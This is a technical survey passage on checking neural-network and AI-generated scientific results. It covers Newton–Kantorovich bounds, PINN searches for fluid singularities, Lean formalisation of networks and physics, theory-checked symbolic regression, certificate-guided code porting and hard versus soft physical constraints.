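The missing step is usually a Newton–Kantorovich argument, which proves that Newton's method would converge without running it to the end. Take $x^2=2$ and the guess 1.4. The residual is $1.4^2-2=-0.04$ and the slope of $x^2$ at 1.4 is 2.8, so the first correction is $0.04/2.8=0.01429$. Now apply the same kind of correction to any nearby number, always with the slope 2.8:

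$$T(x)=x-\frac{x^2-2}{2.8}.$$

$T$ leaves $x$ unchanged exactly when $x^2=2$. Its derivative is $1-x/1.4$, whose size is at most $r/1.4$ within a distance $r$ of the guess. $T$ moves 1.4 itself by 0.01429, and it sends any other point within that distance to within $r\times r/1.4$ of the place where 1.4 lands. If

$$0.01429+\frac{r^2}{1.4}\le r,$$

then $T$ maps the interval from $1.4-r$ to $1.4+r$ into itself. For $r=0.015$ the left side is 0.01445, so the condition holds. Within this interval $T$ also shrinks all distances at least 93-fold, so repeating it leads to a single point that no longer moves. A root therefore lies within 0.015 of 1.4, and it is the only one there. The actual distance is 0.01421, but the proof never uses the value of $\sqrt2$.

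For a wave, the unknown is a function, and the slope becomes a linear operator that describes how the residual responds to small changes in the function. Let $\delta$ be the residual, $K$ a bound on the inverse of this operator, and $L$ a bound on how fast the operator changes. The condition becomes

$$K\delta+KLr^2\le r,$$

which some $r$ satisfies if $4K^2L\delta\le1$. In the example, $K=1/2.8$ and $L=2$. For the water wave, Shavit and colleagues would still have to prove a bound like $K$, with suitable constraints on the wave, and control the nonlinear terms. The certified residual supplies only $\delta$.

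This condition is also why researchers try to reach residuals near $10^{-13}$. The largest permitted residual is $1/(4K^2L)$, which is inversely proportional to $K^2$. With $L=1$, the residual can be as large as $2.5\times10^{-5}$ if $K=100$, but only $2.5\times10^{-13}$ if $K=10^6$.

### Searching for singularities in fluids

Much of the high-precision work on PINNs concerns singularities, in which a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speeds or gradients in finite time. A simulation can't follow a flow to infinity, so researchers rescale the equations. *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses $u'=u^2$ as a simple example. Its solution $u=1/(T-t)$ becomes infinite at time $T$. Substituting $u=U/(T-t)$ gives $U=U^2$, which has the finite solution $U=1$.

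In a fluid, $U$ is a profile that varies in space, and distances are also rescaled as time approaches $T$, at a rate set by a number $\lambda$. The network learns the profile and $\lambda$ together. The zero profile also satisfies the equations, so the designer has to exclude it. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that a hard constraint excludes it much more effectively than a penalty does.

A singularity is stable if slightly different starting flows also lead to it. An unstable one requires an exactly tuned start, so a simulation that advances step by step drifts away from it. A PINN doesn't have this problem because it solves for the rescaled profile directly. Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, used this approach on three systems: the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos (CCF) equation, which is a one-dimensional model, the equations for flow through a porous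 medium, and the Boussinesq equations. With a boundary, the Boussinesq equations behave much like the Euler equations, which describe three-dimensional flow without friction. Two months later, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, improved several of the solutions:

| Solutions | Largest residual, September 2025 | Largest residual, November 2025 |
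|---|---|---|
| CCF, stable and first unstable | about $10^{-13}$ | about $10^{-13}$ |
| CCF, second unstable | about $10^{-7}$ | about $10^{-13}$ |
| Porous medium, stable to third unstable | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-11}$ |
| Boussinesq, stable to third unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | not included |

These are values at sampled points, not certified bounds.

The improvement came from dividing the residual in the training loss by the local steepness of the solution, so that steep regions no longer dominate the loss. With the earlier loss, Wang, Léger and colleagues trained several networks on the same porous-medium problem from different random weights. All reached residuals of about $10^{-6}$, but their solutions differed by about $10^{-4}$ on average and by $10^{-3}$ in the steep region. So for any two solutions that differed this much, at least one had an error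 tens of times larger than its residual. With the new loss, the differences fell to about $10^{-8}$.

The values of $\lambda$ for the second unstable CCF solution are another reason for caution. The September paper gives 0.4703, with a residual of about $10^{-7}$, and the November paper gives 0.47132. Unless the first figure is a misprint, it was wrong by about 0.001.

Few neural candidates have become theorems. The best-known case is the Euler equations with a boundary, for which Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved that a smooth flow can form a singularity. According to Wang, Bennani and colleagues, PINNs had already found the profile of that singularity. However, in a paper with Wang and Liu, Hou writes that the profile in the proof came from conventional time-stepping, and Quanta Magazine (2022) traces the approximate solution behind the proof to 2013. So the theorem supports what the network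 found, but the proof didn't use the network. In September 2025, Wang, Bennani and colleagues mentioned that a proof for the first unstable CCF solution was in preparation.

They say computer-assisted proofs currently require an accuracy of $10^{-13}$. But under the Newton–Kantorovich condition, the required accuracy depends on the equation, and the proof sought in the next example involves a much larger residual.

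### A candidate for the Euler equations without a boundary

Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3*, used a PINN to look for a singularity in unbounded space, with no wall to help concentrate the flow. They let the singularity drift along the flow's axis of symmetry and treated its speed as another unknown. When they instead imposed the mirror symmetry common in searches for a stationary singularity, training consistently failed. The widely used Adam optimiser stalled at a mean squared residual of about $10^{-4}$, while two more elaborate methods, used one after the other, reduced it to about $10^{-10}$.

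Hou and colleagues simulated versions of the equations with weakened convection, the process by which a flow carries its own motion along. The simulated flow approached a singularity of this type at up to 30% of full convection, but not at 40%. The PINN found approximate profiles all the way to 100%, so a singular profile may exist even when the simulated flow doesn't approach it.

Ganeshram and colleagues then fitted piecewise polynomials, known as splines, to the network's output. Exact derivatives and bounds are easier to compute for splines than from a network's weights. Haugen and colleagues suggest that their own bounds on network derivatives could simplify this stage. Ganeshram and colleagues used Arb to bound the residuals of the fitted profile. The root mean square residual over the domain ranges from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-4}$, depending on the equation. The largest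 residual at any point is 0.0085.

Whether this is small enough depends on stability. Let $E$ measure the distance between the rescaled flow and the profile. Ganeshram and colleagues aim to prove

$$\frac{d}{dt}E^2\le-\Lambda E^2+\Lambda_3E^3+\Lambda_RE,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the strength of the damping that pulls the flow back, $\Lambda_3$ limits the nonlinear effects, and $\Lambda_R$ comes from the residual. If some distance $\delta$ satisfies

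$$\Lambda_3\delta+\frac{\Lambda_R}{\delta}<\Lambda,$$

then $E$ can't grow past $\delta$, and a flow that starts closer than that stays close. In the original units, such a flow becomes infinite in finite time. Multiplying by $\delta$ gives a quadratic condition like the one for $x^2=2$, and it has a solution only if $4\Lambda_3\Lambda_R<\Lambda^2$. With a damping of 0.1 and $\Lambda_3=10$, for instance, $\Lambda_R$ would have to be below $2.5\times10^{-4}$.

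The proof is unfinished. The main linear terms damp disturbances except near two points where the rescaled flow nearly stands still. Ganeshram and colleagues propose separate estimates for these points, but they still have to certify the remaining linear terms and show that the damping outweighs everything else. They also need to prove that the rescaled flow exists for all rescaled time.

They call the remaining work mainly computational, though the companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3* (2026), says some estimates may need refinement. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) was more cautious. He called the profile a promising candidate but wrote that proving its stability may still take enormous computational and theoretical effort. Anandkumar's blog had announced the result as a *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*,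 but the paper's present title no longer includes the word "stable".

### Putting the network itself into Lean

Replacing a network with a simpler formula works well for a single solution. But a surrogate or controller has to keep running as a network, so a useful theorem must be about the network itself. Usually a programmer trains the network in one system and exports it to a file for a verification program to check. If the conversion changes how the network pads an image or orders its data, the verification program may prove a property of a different computation from the one that runs.

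*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting users define and run networks inside Lean. It translates a supported network into a graph of basic operations, each with a mathematical definition, and uses the same graph to run, differentiate and verify the network. Depending on the use, the graph can be evaluated with real numbers, floating-point numbers or intervals. For example, a unit that multiplies its input by 0.1 turns 3 into exactly 0.3 in real arithmetic, which suits proofs, and into about 0.30000001 in 32-bit floating point. In interval arithmetic, it turns the input range [2, 3] into [0.2, 0.3]. FloatLib, a library described in TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, lets users choose the precision and prove bounds on the rounding error.

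George and colleagues also prove that backpropagation computes the correct derivative of any supported graph if the rule for each basic operation is correct. The proof covers the derivatives in a PINN's residual. TorchLean also makes each array's dimensions part of its type, so Lean rejects a network with mismatched layers before the network runs.

TorchLean can compute its own interval and CROWN bounds, or check certificates from outside programs against the graph. The verified part does not include routines for graphics cards, Arb or other external solvers. Users who run a network on a graphics card still have to trust that the card's routines match the definitions in Lean.

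Checking numerical certificates in Lean could remove the two unchecked assumptions that are the weakest point of the water-wave theorem. Ganeshram and colleagues say that, for the Euler profile, Lean uses TorchLean to replay and verify the certificates from Julia. Their companion paper describes a looser arrangement, in which Julia carries out the certified calculations separately and the formalisation connects them to the symbolic proof. Proof assistants can verify substantial numerical work. In 2018, Fabian Immler used one to verify a solver for ordinary differential equations, which he applied to the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos.

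## Checking proposed laws, derivations and programs against stated theory

The methods described so far check predictions against known equations. In symbolic regression, the program has to find the equation. The user supplies measurements and a list of operations, such as addition, division and square roots, and the program searches for short formulas that use only those operations and fit the data. A neural network, an evolutionary search or a conventional optimiser can propose the candidate formulas.

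Programs can propose formulas much faster than experts can check them. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, call this a verification bottleneck. They argue that discovery won't speed up much unless scientists automate the checking too.

### Why a good fit isn't enough

Kepler's third law gives the time $p$ that two bodies take to orbit each other. In suitable units, it is $p=\sqrt{d^3/(m_1+m_2)}$, where $d$ is the distance between the bodies and $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *AI Descartes*, ran symbolic regression on measurements of binary stars and got these three formulas, among others:

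| Formula for $p$ | Largest error against the data | Largest error against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| A long sum of powers of $d$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| $(\sqrt{d^3}+m_1^3m_2/\sqrt d)/\sqrt{m_1+m_2}$ | 0.31% | 0.31% |
| $\sqrt{d^3/(0.9967m_1+m_2)}$ | 0.53% | 0.08% |

The last column compares each formula with the period that Newtonian mechanics implies for the same stars. The formula that fits the data best is the furthest from the theory, probably because its extra terms fit measurement noise. The third formula is Kepler's law, except that it has 0.9967 where the law has 1.

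Data can also leave out something that matters. For the planets of the solar system, the program found $p=\sqrt{0.1319\,d^3}$, which is within 0.7% of every measurement but contains no masses. The planets all orbit the same sun and are much lighter than it, so the data can't show how the period depends on mass. More generally, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that when measurements are scarce or noisy, many formulas can fit them about equally well, though most conflict with background theory.

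### Measuring the distance from a theory

AI-Descartes, the system that produced these formulas by optimisation, passes them to a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, with a list of axioms. For Kepler's law, the axioms define the centre of mass and the gravitational and centrifugal forces, set the two forces equal, and relate the period to the frequency. The prover could not derive any of the proposed formulas from these axioms, because a fitted constant such as 0.9967 is almost never exactly right.

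AI-Descartes therefore also measures how far a formula is from the theory. The axioms determine $p$ for any given masses and distance, even if nobody has written down a formula for it. The prover can bound the relative difference between this $p$ and the candidate formula's value, at the data points or over a whole range of values. For the third formula in the table, the difference is at most 0.2% over the range of the data. For the other two, the prover ran out of time. The system then widens the range of one variable tenfold. If the error grows, the formula depends on that variable in the wrong way. The formula for the solar system passes this test for distance but fails it for both masses.

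Fitted constants are no obstacle if the theory itself leaves them open. Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface assumes a fixed number of sites, $S_0$, each of which holds one molecule. If $q$ sites are full, molecules land on the empty ones at a rate $k_ap(S_0-q)$, where $p$ is now the pressure, and leave the full ones at a rate $k_dq$. In equilibrium the rates are equal, which gives

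$$q=\frac{p}{c_1p+c_2},\qquad c_1=\frac1{S_0},\quad c_2=\frac{k_d}{k_aS_0}.$$

AI-Descartes proposed $q=p/(0.00927p+0.0759)$ for the amount of gas $q$ at pressure $p$, using data on methane and mica. It then replaced the two numbers with unknowns, and its prover showed that some positive values make the formula follow from the axioms. A rival formula, $(p^2+2p-1)/(0.00888p^2+0.118p)$, fitted the data better, with a largest error of 4.9% instead of 12.6%, but it gives a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41 in the units of the data.

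An error of 12.6% is still large, so the theory may be too simple for this surface. Langmuir's theory also has a version with two kinds of site. For another gas and material, the program found formulas of that form, but the prover timed out on them. Cornelio and colleagues list such timeouts as a limitation, because no algorithm can settle every question in the logic they use. They also assume that the axioms are complete and correct.

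### Polynomial certificates

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after proposing a formula. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor, AI-Hilbert, which uses theory and data in one search. The axioms and the law must be polynomial equations or inequalities, which allows proofs of a very simple form.

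For example, suppose an object of mass $m$ moves in a circle of radius $r$ at speed $v$. The axioms are $F-ma=0$, which relates the force $F$ to the acceleration $a$, and $ar-v^2=0$, which gives the acceleration of circular motion. Multiplying the first by $r$ and the second by $m$, then adding them, gives

$$r(F-ma)+m(ar-v^2)=Fr-mv^2 .$$

When both axioms hold, the left side is zero, so $Fr=mv^2$. The certificate consists of the multipliers $r$ and $m$. A program checks it by expanding the left side and comparing it with the right, term by term.

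Finding the multipliers is also manageable. Suppose nobody can measure $a$, so the law must not contain it. With the multipliers $\alpha r$ and $\beta m$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown numbers, the sum is

$$\alpha Fr+(\beta-\alpha)\,mar-\beta mv^2,$$

and $a$ disappears only if $\alpha=\beta$. In general, the multipliers are longer polynomials with many unknown coefficients, but each term still gives one linear equation, and a standard solver can handle many thousands of these.

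Multipliers for inequality axioms can't be negative, so AI-Hilbert uses sums of squares. For example, $x-1\ge0$ implies $x^2-1\ge0$ because $x^2-1=(x-1)^2+2(x-1)$. Under mild conditions, the Positivstellensatz guarantees such a certificate for any polynomial that is strictly positive wherever the axioms hold, though the multipliers can be very long.

If the axioms are complete, AI-Hilbert can derive a law without data. Cory-Wright and colleagues used it this way to derive laws for the speed of a fluid in a pipe and for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. The gravitational-wave derivation involved 416,392 candidate terms and a machine with 640 GB of memory. Writing out the problem took four hours, and solving it took seven seconds. The certificate has only three multipliers, one for each axiom.

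Otherwise, AI-Hilbert looks for a polynomial $q$ that makes

$$\sum_i|q(x_i)|+\lambda\,\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert q-\sum_j\beta_jh_j\Big\rVert$$

small. The first part measures how badly the law $q=0$ fits the data points $x_i$. The second is the distance between $q$ and the nearest combination of the axioms $h_j=0$, measured by their coefficients. The user chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much weight the theory gets.

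### False and missing axioms

A certificate proves only that the law follows from the axioms. If the axioms contradict each other, everything follows from them. From $x=0$ and $x-1=0$, for instance, we can prove $q=0$ for any polynomial $q$ whatever, since

$$q\cdot x-q\cdot(x-1)=q .$$

A checker would correctly accept this certificate. AI-Hilbert therefore lets the user limit how many axioms a derivation may use, and it uses the data to help determine which ones to drop.

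In one test, Cory-Wright and colleagues gave AI-Hilbert the five axioms for Kepler's law and a false sixth, a formula AI-Descartes had fitted to data on planets, which ignores the mass of the smaller body. Limited to five axioms and given measurements from four binary stars, AI-Hilbert left out the false axiom and derived Kepler's law. In another test, they gave it axioms that included the false claim that light picks up the speed of its source, as a thrown ball does. AI-Hilbert used measurements from atomic clocks to rule this axiom out and derived Einstein's formula for the slowing of moving clocks. Both tests were easier than real research would be, because the user knew how many axioms were false and, in the clock test, had narrowed the choice to two axioms.

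Sometimes an experiment contradicts a certified result, which means that an assumption is false. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ can each be only $+1$ or $-1$, at least two of them must be equal, so

$$P(A=B)+P(A=C)+P(B=C)=1+2P(A=B=C)\ge1 .$$

AI-Hilbert derived this bound, one of the Bell inequalities, from the axioms of probability. Experiments with quantum particles violate it. The algebra is right, so the false assumption must be that the three quantities have a joint probability distribution.

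Data can partly replace a missing axiom. With noise-free artificial data, AI-Hilbert needed 46 data points to find Kepler's law without the axiom about the centre of mass, and 71 without any axioms. With fewer points, it returned a wrong law that fitted the data almost perfectly.

A 2025 successor works in the opposite direction. Srivastava, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI Noether*, start from a law that the known axioms can't explain and search for the missing axiom. In the circular motion example, suppose we know $F=ma$ and have found $Fr=mv^2$ from data. Subtracting what we can already explain leaves

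$$(Fr-mv^2)-r(F-ma)=m(ar-v^2).$$

This must be zero, so either $m=0$ or $ar=v^2$. Either equation implies the law when combined with $F=ma$, but $m=0$ does so only for an object with no mass and no force on it. AI-Noether discards such trivial cases by checking whether the new axioms still allow all the situations that the law allows. It does not need data on $a$.

Srivastava and colleagues removed single axioms from nine known theories, and the system recovered nearly all of the axioms. When they removed two or three at once from six theories, it found an explanation in 37 of 100 cases. It can also return more than one answer. Without the axiom that frequency times period equals 1, it proposed both 1 and −1 for the product, because Kepler's law contains only the square of the period.

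According to *ERBench* (2026), another system, AI-Newton, needs no axioms from the user. It looks for quantities that stay constant in the data and uses them to define concepts such as mass and energy.

All these tests involved rediscovering known laws, mostly from physics. Theories in biology and much of chemistry are less formal and depend more on context, as Cornelio and colleagues point out in their 2025 review, so there is often no complete list of axioms to derive a law from.

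### Physics and chemistry in Lean

Most physical theories need derivatives, integrals or limits. Polynomials can't express these directly, but Lean can, as it did for the water wave in the previous section. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) gave early examples of proofs in chemical theory, and language models now write many such proofs.

The first step is to turn a problem into a statement that Lean can check. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 200 problems from university textbooks and physics competitions. It rewrote "find the answer" as "prove that the answer is this" and listed the given conditions and physical laws as hypotheses. Each quantity has a unit, so Lean can distinguish a length from a time. In one problem, an object's position after $t$ seconds is $3t^2-2t$ metres, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6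 m/s² and its starting velocity is −2 m/s. One expert wrote each statement, and at least two others checked it.

Eight language models then generated candidate proofs, with 16 attempts per problem. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 39.5% of the statements when given a library of physical units and theorems, and 7.5% without it. The best of the smaller models trained specifically for mathematical proofs proved 14.5% with the library. Gemini solved 74% of the easier competition problems but none of the 34 hard ones.

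These are scores for 2025 models, and AI systems have since formalised whole textbooks. In *AxQM*, Yin, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to help formalise most of *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, the standard textbook by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang. They covered 505 of its 687 theorems, exercises and other items, leaving out those that aren't rigorous mathematical statements about finite-dimensional systems. They published 1,019 of the formalised statements as a test for other systems and kept the proofs private. The longest proof needed more than 450 definitions and lemmas beyond the published library.

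Lean checks that every step in a submitted proof follows from the previous ones, that no step is a placeholder, and that the proof adds no new axioms. A reviewer who accepts the statement being proved doesn't have to read the proof.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means the same thing as the textbook's. Yin and colleagues give the example of proving that an object with constant acceleration $a$, starting from rest, travels a distance proportional to the square of the time. A careless translation defines "distance travelled" as $\tfrac12at^2$ and then proves that it equals $\tfrac12at^2$, which Lean accepts although it proves nothing about motion. A faithful translation describes the position as a function $x(t)$ with $x''=a$, $x(0)=0$ and $x'(0)=0$, and proves that $x(t)=\tfrac12at^2$ by integrating the equation of motion, which the careless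 version skips.

They found similar faults in published tests for quantum computing. One problem was to show that an error $f(m)$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/m$, meaning that a single constant $K$ satisfies $f(m)\le K/m$ for every $m$. The Lean version let $K$ differ for each $m$, so the statement holds for every function by setting $K=m\,f(m)$. Another problem concerned what a quantum circuit does to a combination of two states. The Lean version never described the circuit and assumed its effect on each state, which was the hard part to prove.

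Whoever formalizes a problem has some choice about how much the statement assumes. In the problem about an object whose position is $3t^2-2t$ metres, the formula $x=\tfrac12at^2+v_0t$ is one of the hypotheses, so the proof only has to match coefficients. Assuming the formula is reasonable for a textbook exercise, but the proof would not show that a model can derive it.

Yin and colleagues argue that physics is more exposed to this problem than mathematics. A mathematical text is already about mathematical objects, but physicists move freely between real objects and the mathematics that describes them, and no proof assistant can check that step. The natural sciences also have no agreed set of axioms. Cornelio and colleagues conclude in their review that methods for training AI systems with Lean can't be applied broadly to scientific discovery. Contributors to Physlib, a shared library of physics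 in Lean, avoid the need for one set of axioms by choosing a suitable starting point in each area and deriving what follows. They can replace a starting point with a more fundamental one later.

A formalisation can introduce extra hypotheses even when the translator is careful. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*, a mathematics paper from 2026, describes how GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days formalising nearly all of its results. The work exposed gaps in two arguments that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired the gaps. But when the author compared the Lean version with the manuscript, two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that were not in the manuscript. The model later removed these assumptions.

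Tools and shared definitions can make this comparison easier, though neither rules out mistakes. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption it formalises in the paper, and marks those that aren't in the paper's text. The author can then check the hypotheses one by one without reading the Lean proofs. In the library by Yin and colleagues, the typical textbook item shares 84% of the definitions and lemmas it relies on with at least one other item, so a wrong definition would probably cause problems elsewhere.

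### An error in a published theorem

Formalisation has exposed at least one serious error in physics. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add to Physlib a standard result from a widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel. The result concerns the stability of a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics, with two Higgs doublets instead of one. Such a theory is stable only if its potential energy can't fall without limit.

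The potential can be written as

$$V=K\,J_2(k)+K^2J_4(k),$$

where $K\ge0$ measures the overall size of the fields and $k$ is a vector of length at most 1 that describes how the two doublets relate to each other. The 2006 paper treated the potential as stable if, for every $k$, either $J_4$ is positive, or $J_4$ is zero and $J_2$ is not negative. This does prevent $V$ from falling without limit for any single $k$. But if $J_2$ is negative and $J_4$ positive, the lowest value of $V$ is $-J_2^2/(4J_4)$, and this can get lower and lower as $k$ changes.

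Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2=k_2$ and $J_4=(1-k_1)^2$. $J_4$ is zero only at $k=(1,0,0)$, where $J_2$ is also zero, so the condition holds. For nearby $k$ of length 1 with $k_3=0$, the lowest potential is about −100 at $k_2=-0.1$ and about −10,000 at $k_2=-0.01$. It falls without limit as $k_2$ approaches zero from below, so the potential is unstable and the paper's main theorem on stability is false. A correct condition, also proved in Lean, requires $J_4\ge0$ everywhere and a single number $c$ such that $J_2^2\le4cJ_4$ wherever $J_2$ is negative.

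Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later work, because the error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use just the $J_4$ part. He knows of no earlier case in which formalisation revealed a non-trivial error in a physics paper. He had chosen this paper because he expected it to be correct, and it was among the first physics research papers anyone tried to formalise, so he suspects there are many more such errors. One case is too few to estimate how many. He wrote the Lean code without extensive use of AI. Cheaper formalisation would make a wider search practical, and with language models, one physicist produced the 200 formal physics proofs in *FormalScience* (2026) within a month, for about $50.

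### Porting simulation code

Language models also propose programs, and a symbolic checker can reject faulty ones. Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used this approach in *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* to move two Geant4 functions from ordinary processors to graphics cards. Geant4 simulates how particles pass through matter, and physicists use it to model detectors and medical imaging. One function handles photons that scatter off electrons, and the other handles the fragments of a broken nucleus.

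In one system, a language model repeatedly modifies a program, and a set of checks accepts or rejects each version. Telling the model about a failure doesn't prevent it from repeating the mistake, so the system records each failure in a certificate listing the conflicting choices, the requirement they broke, and the evidence. The system uses the certificate to derive a restriction, for example that two choices must not occur together. It then checks the restriction and enforces it on all later versions. Programs that solve logic puzzles derive restrictions from dead ends in a similar way.

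These certificates explain why a program failed, so they don't prove that an accepted program is correct. The evidence for correctness comes from the checks, only some of which are proofs. Lean verifies that the rules for dividing up the work cause every input to be processed exactly once, with the right sequence of random numbers. Another tool checks array indices within a bounded number of steps. The other checks run the program to compare its outputs with the original's, test conservation laws and look for memory errors. Jha and colleagues state that these checks don't prove the program equivalent to the original.

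To measure the effect of the certificates, they ran the search with and without them, varying only the settings with which the code runs:

| | Without certificates | With certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass all required checks | 55% | 90% |
| Proposals that pass and are over 10% faster | 50% | 80% |
| Proposals that pass and are over 20% faster | 30% | 35% |
| Best speed gain on withheld inputs | 66.5% | 68.6% |
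| Cost of model calls | $0.054 | $0.078 |

The certificates made failures much rarer but hardly improved the best result. They raised the cost of the search by 46% but lowered the cost per passing proposal by 11%. All the shares are multiples of 5%, so each search may have included as few as 20 proposals, and a difference based on so few would be uncertain.

The finished functions ran 14 and 24 times as fast as the originals, including the time to move data to and from the graphics card. For photon scattering, the generated code processed about 15% more inputs per second on the card than a version written by experts. Jha and colleagues did not measure how much faster a full simulation would run.

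A program can fail even when each of its functions passes its own tests. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code translated NICAM, a global atmospheric model, from Fortran to C++. The component tests passed despite an error in how the program set the initial surface temperature. Such tests give each routine correct inputs from the original program, so they can miss mistakes in the code that normally produces those inputs. Catching these mistakes requires running the whole model and having people review the code, but the agent wrote code faster than the person in charge could inspect it.

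## What integration costs in accuracy, computing and labour

Adding rules, bounds or proofs to a neural predictor takes computing time and human work, and can change the accuracy of its predictions. Hard constraints lowered the error in some of the tests described above and raised it in others, and most of those tests used simulated data.

### Hard and soft constraints on measured data

Pavšek, Rittig and Mitsos (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Hard- and Soft-Constrained Physics-Informed Molecular Machine Learning*, used laboratory measurements instead. Their networks take in a molecule's structure and a temperature $T$, and predict four properties of a liquid in equilibrium with its vapour. These are the vapour pressure $p$, the volumes $V_L$ and $V_V$ of one mole of liquid and of vapour, and the enthalpy of vaporisation $\Delta H$, which is the heat needed to evaporate one mole. The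 Clapeyron equation links them exactly:

$$\Delta H=T\,(V_V-V_L)\,\frac{dp}{dT}.$$

The data cover 879 molecules, with 78,840 values for pressure and 43,056 for liquid volume, but only 2,206 for vapour volume and 1,057 for enthalpy. Pavšek and colleagues trained each model on 80% of the molecules from ten random starting points, or seeds, and tested on the rest.

They compared three versions of a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. Two have a soft constraint that penalises the squared relative deviation from the equation. One gives the penalty a fixed weight, and the other uses the augmented Lagrangian method to increase the weight during training while a violation remains. The hard-constrained version predicts the pressure and the two volumes, then computes the enthalpy from the equation. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the base-10 logarithm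 of each property, where 0.3 means a factor of 2.

| | Soft, fixed weight | Soft, adjusted weight | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vapour pressure | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Vapour volume | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Liquid volume | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| Enthalpy of vaporisation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Deviation from the Clapeyron equation | 8% | 6% | 0.00001% |

The hard constraint made the four predictions consistent to about one part in ten million, but the predicted vapour pressure was still typically off by a factor of almost 2. The three versions were about equally accurate for the pressure and the vapour volume.

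For the enthalpy, seven of the ten hard-constrained networks were as accurate as the soft-constrained ones and the other three were much less accurate, so the average represents neither group well. Training several networks and keeping the one that does best on validation data would probably avoid such failures, but it multiplies the training time.

Pavšek and colleagues recommend the augmented Lagrangian method for all soft constraints of this kind. With it, the squared deviation from the equation halved, and training took 27 passes through the data instead of 40. The smaller deviation may not be due to the method, because the deviation varied about as much between random seeds as between the two methods, and the two networks also had different activation functions.

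### Why the derived property did worst

The enthalpy depends on the slope of the pressure curve, so a small ripple in the curve can cause a much larger error in the enthalpy. For example, at water's normal boiling point, the vapour pressure rises by about 3.5% per degree. Suppose a predicted curve stays within 1% of the true values but has a ripple that repeats every 10 degrees. The ripple's slope reaches $0.01\times2\pi/10$, or about 0.6% per degree, so the computed enthalpy can be off by 18%.

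Near the critical point, liquid and vapour become indistinguishable and $V_V-V_L$ is a small difference between similar numbers, so small errors in the volumes cause large relative errors in the difference. If the volumes are 1.2 and 1.0 in some unit, a 5% error in the larger one changes the difference from 0.20 to 0.26, which is a 30% error. A soft constraint spreads the resulting disagreement over all four predictions, but the hard-constrained network puts all of it into the enthalpy.

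The calculation also made training harder. The networks are trained on logarithms, which are defined only for positive numbers, but the equation can give a negative enthalpy, for example when the predicted pressure falls as temperature rises. Pavšek and colleagues replace negative values with zero and add a tiny positive number. The gradient of the enthalpy error is then zero at those points, so that error doesn't show how to correct the prediction. They attribute the three failures largely to this step. Scarce data may have contributed, since only about one data point in a hundred includes an enthalpy. The soft penalty gives a training signal for all four properties at every point, though Pavšek and colleagues aren't sure that it improves accuracy as well as consistency.

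A designer can choose which property to derive, and this choice can greatly affect the error. In the earlier example, with the rule $y_1+0.5y_2=5$, the truth $(2,6)$ and the prediction $(3,6)$, projection left an error of 0.45. Keeping $y_1$ and computing $y_2$ from the rule gives $(3,4)$, with an error of 2.24, while keeping $y_2$ and computing $y_1$ gives the true values. Pavšek and colleagues chose to derive the enthalpy because deriving another property would have required division or integration inside the network, which can be numerically unstable.

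The hard constraint improved the shape of the enthalpy curves, which should fall steadily and reach zero at the critical temperature. For 2-bromopropane and 1-bromobutane, the soft-constrained network predicted a peak that doesn't exist. The hard-constrained network followed the expected trend more closely, even though it generally fitted the measured values less well.

### Cases where hard constraints help

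Rittig and Mitsos had earlier compared the two approaches on activity coefficients, which measure how far each component of a mixture departs from ideal behaviour. According to Pavšek and colleagues, the hard-constrained network was at least as accurate there, and it obeyed its equation exactly. It predicts a single function $g(x)$, the excess Gibbs energy in suitable units, where $x$ is the share of the first component in a two-component mixture. The coefficients $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ follow from

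$$\ln\gamma_1=g+(1-x)\,g',\qquad \ln\gamma_2=g-x\,g'.$$

The Gibbs–Duhem equation requires $x(\ln\gamma_1)'+(1-x)(\ln\gamma_2)'=0$. The slopes of the two logarithms are $(1-x)g''$ and $-xg''$, so the sum is zero whatever $g$ the network predicts. Measurements of either coefficient train the same function, so neither coefficient has to be adjusted to make up for errors in the other. The logarithms can also be negative, so the network doesn't need the step that blocked the gradient. The test was also easier because the data came from simulations and contained no measurement noise.

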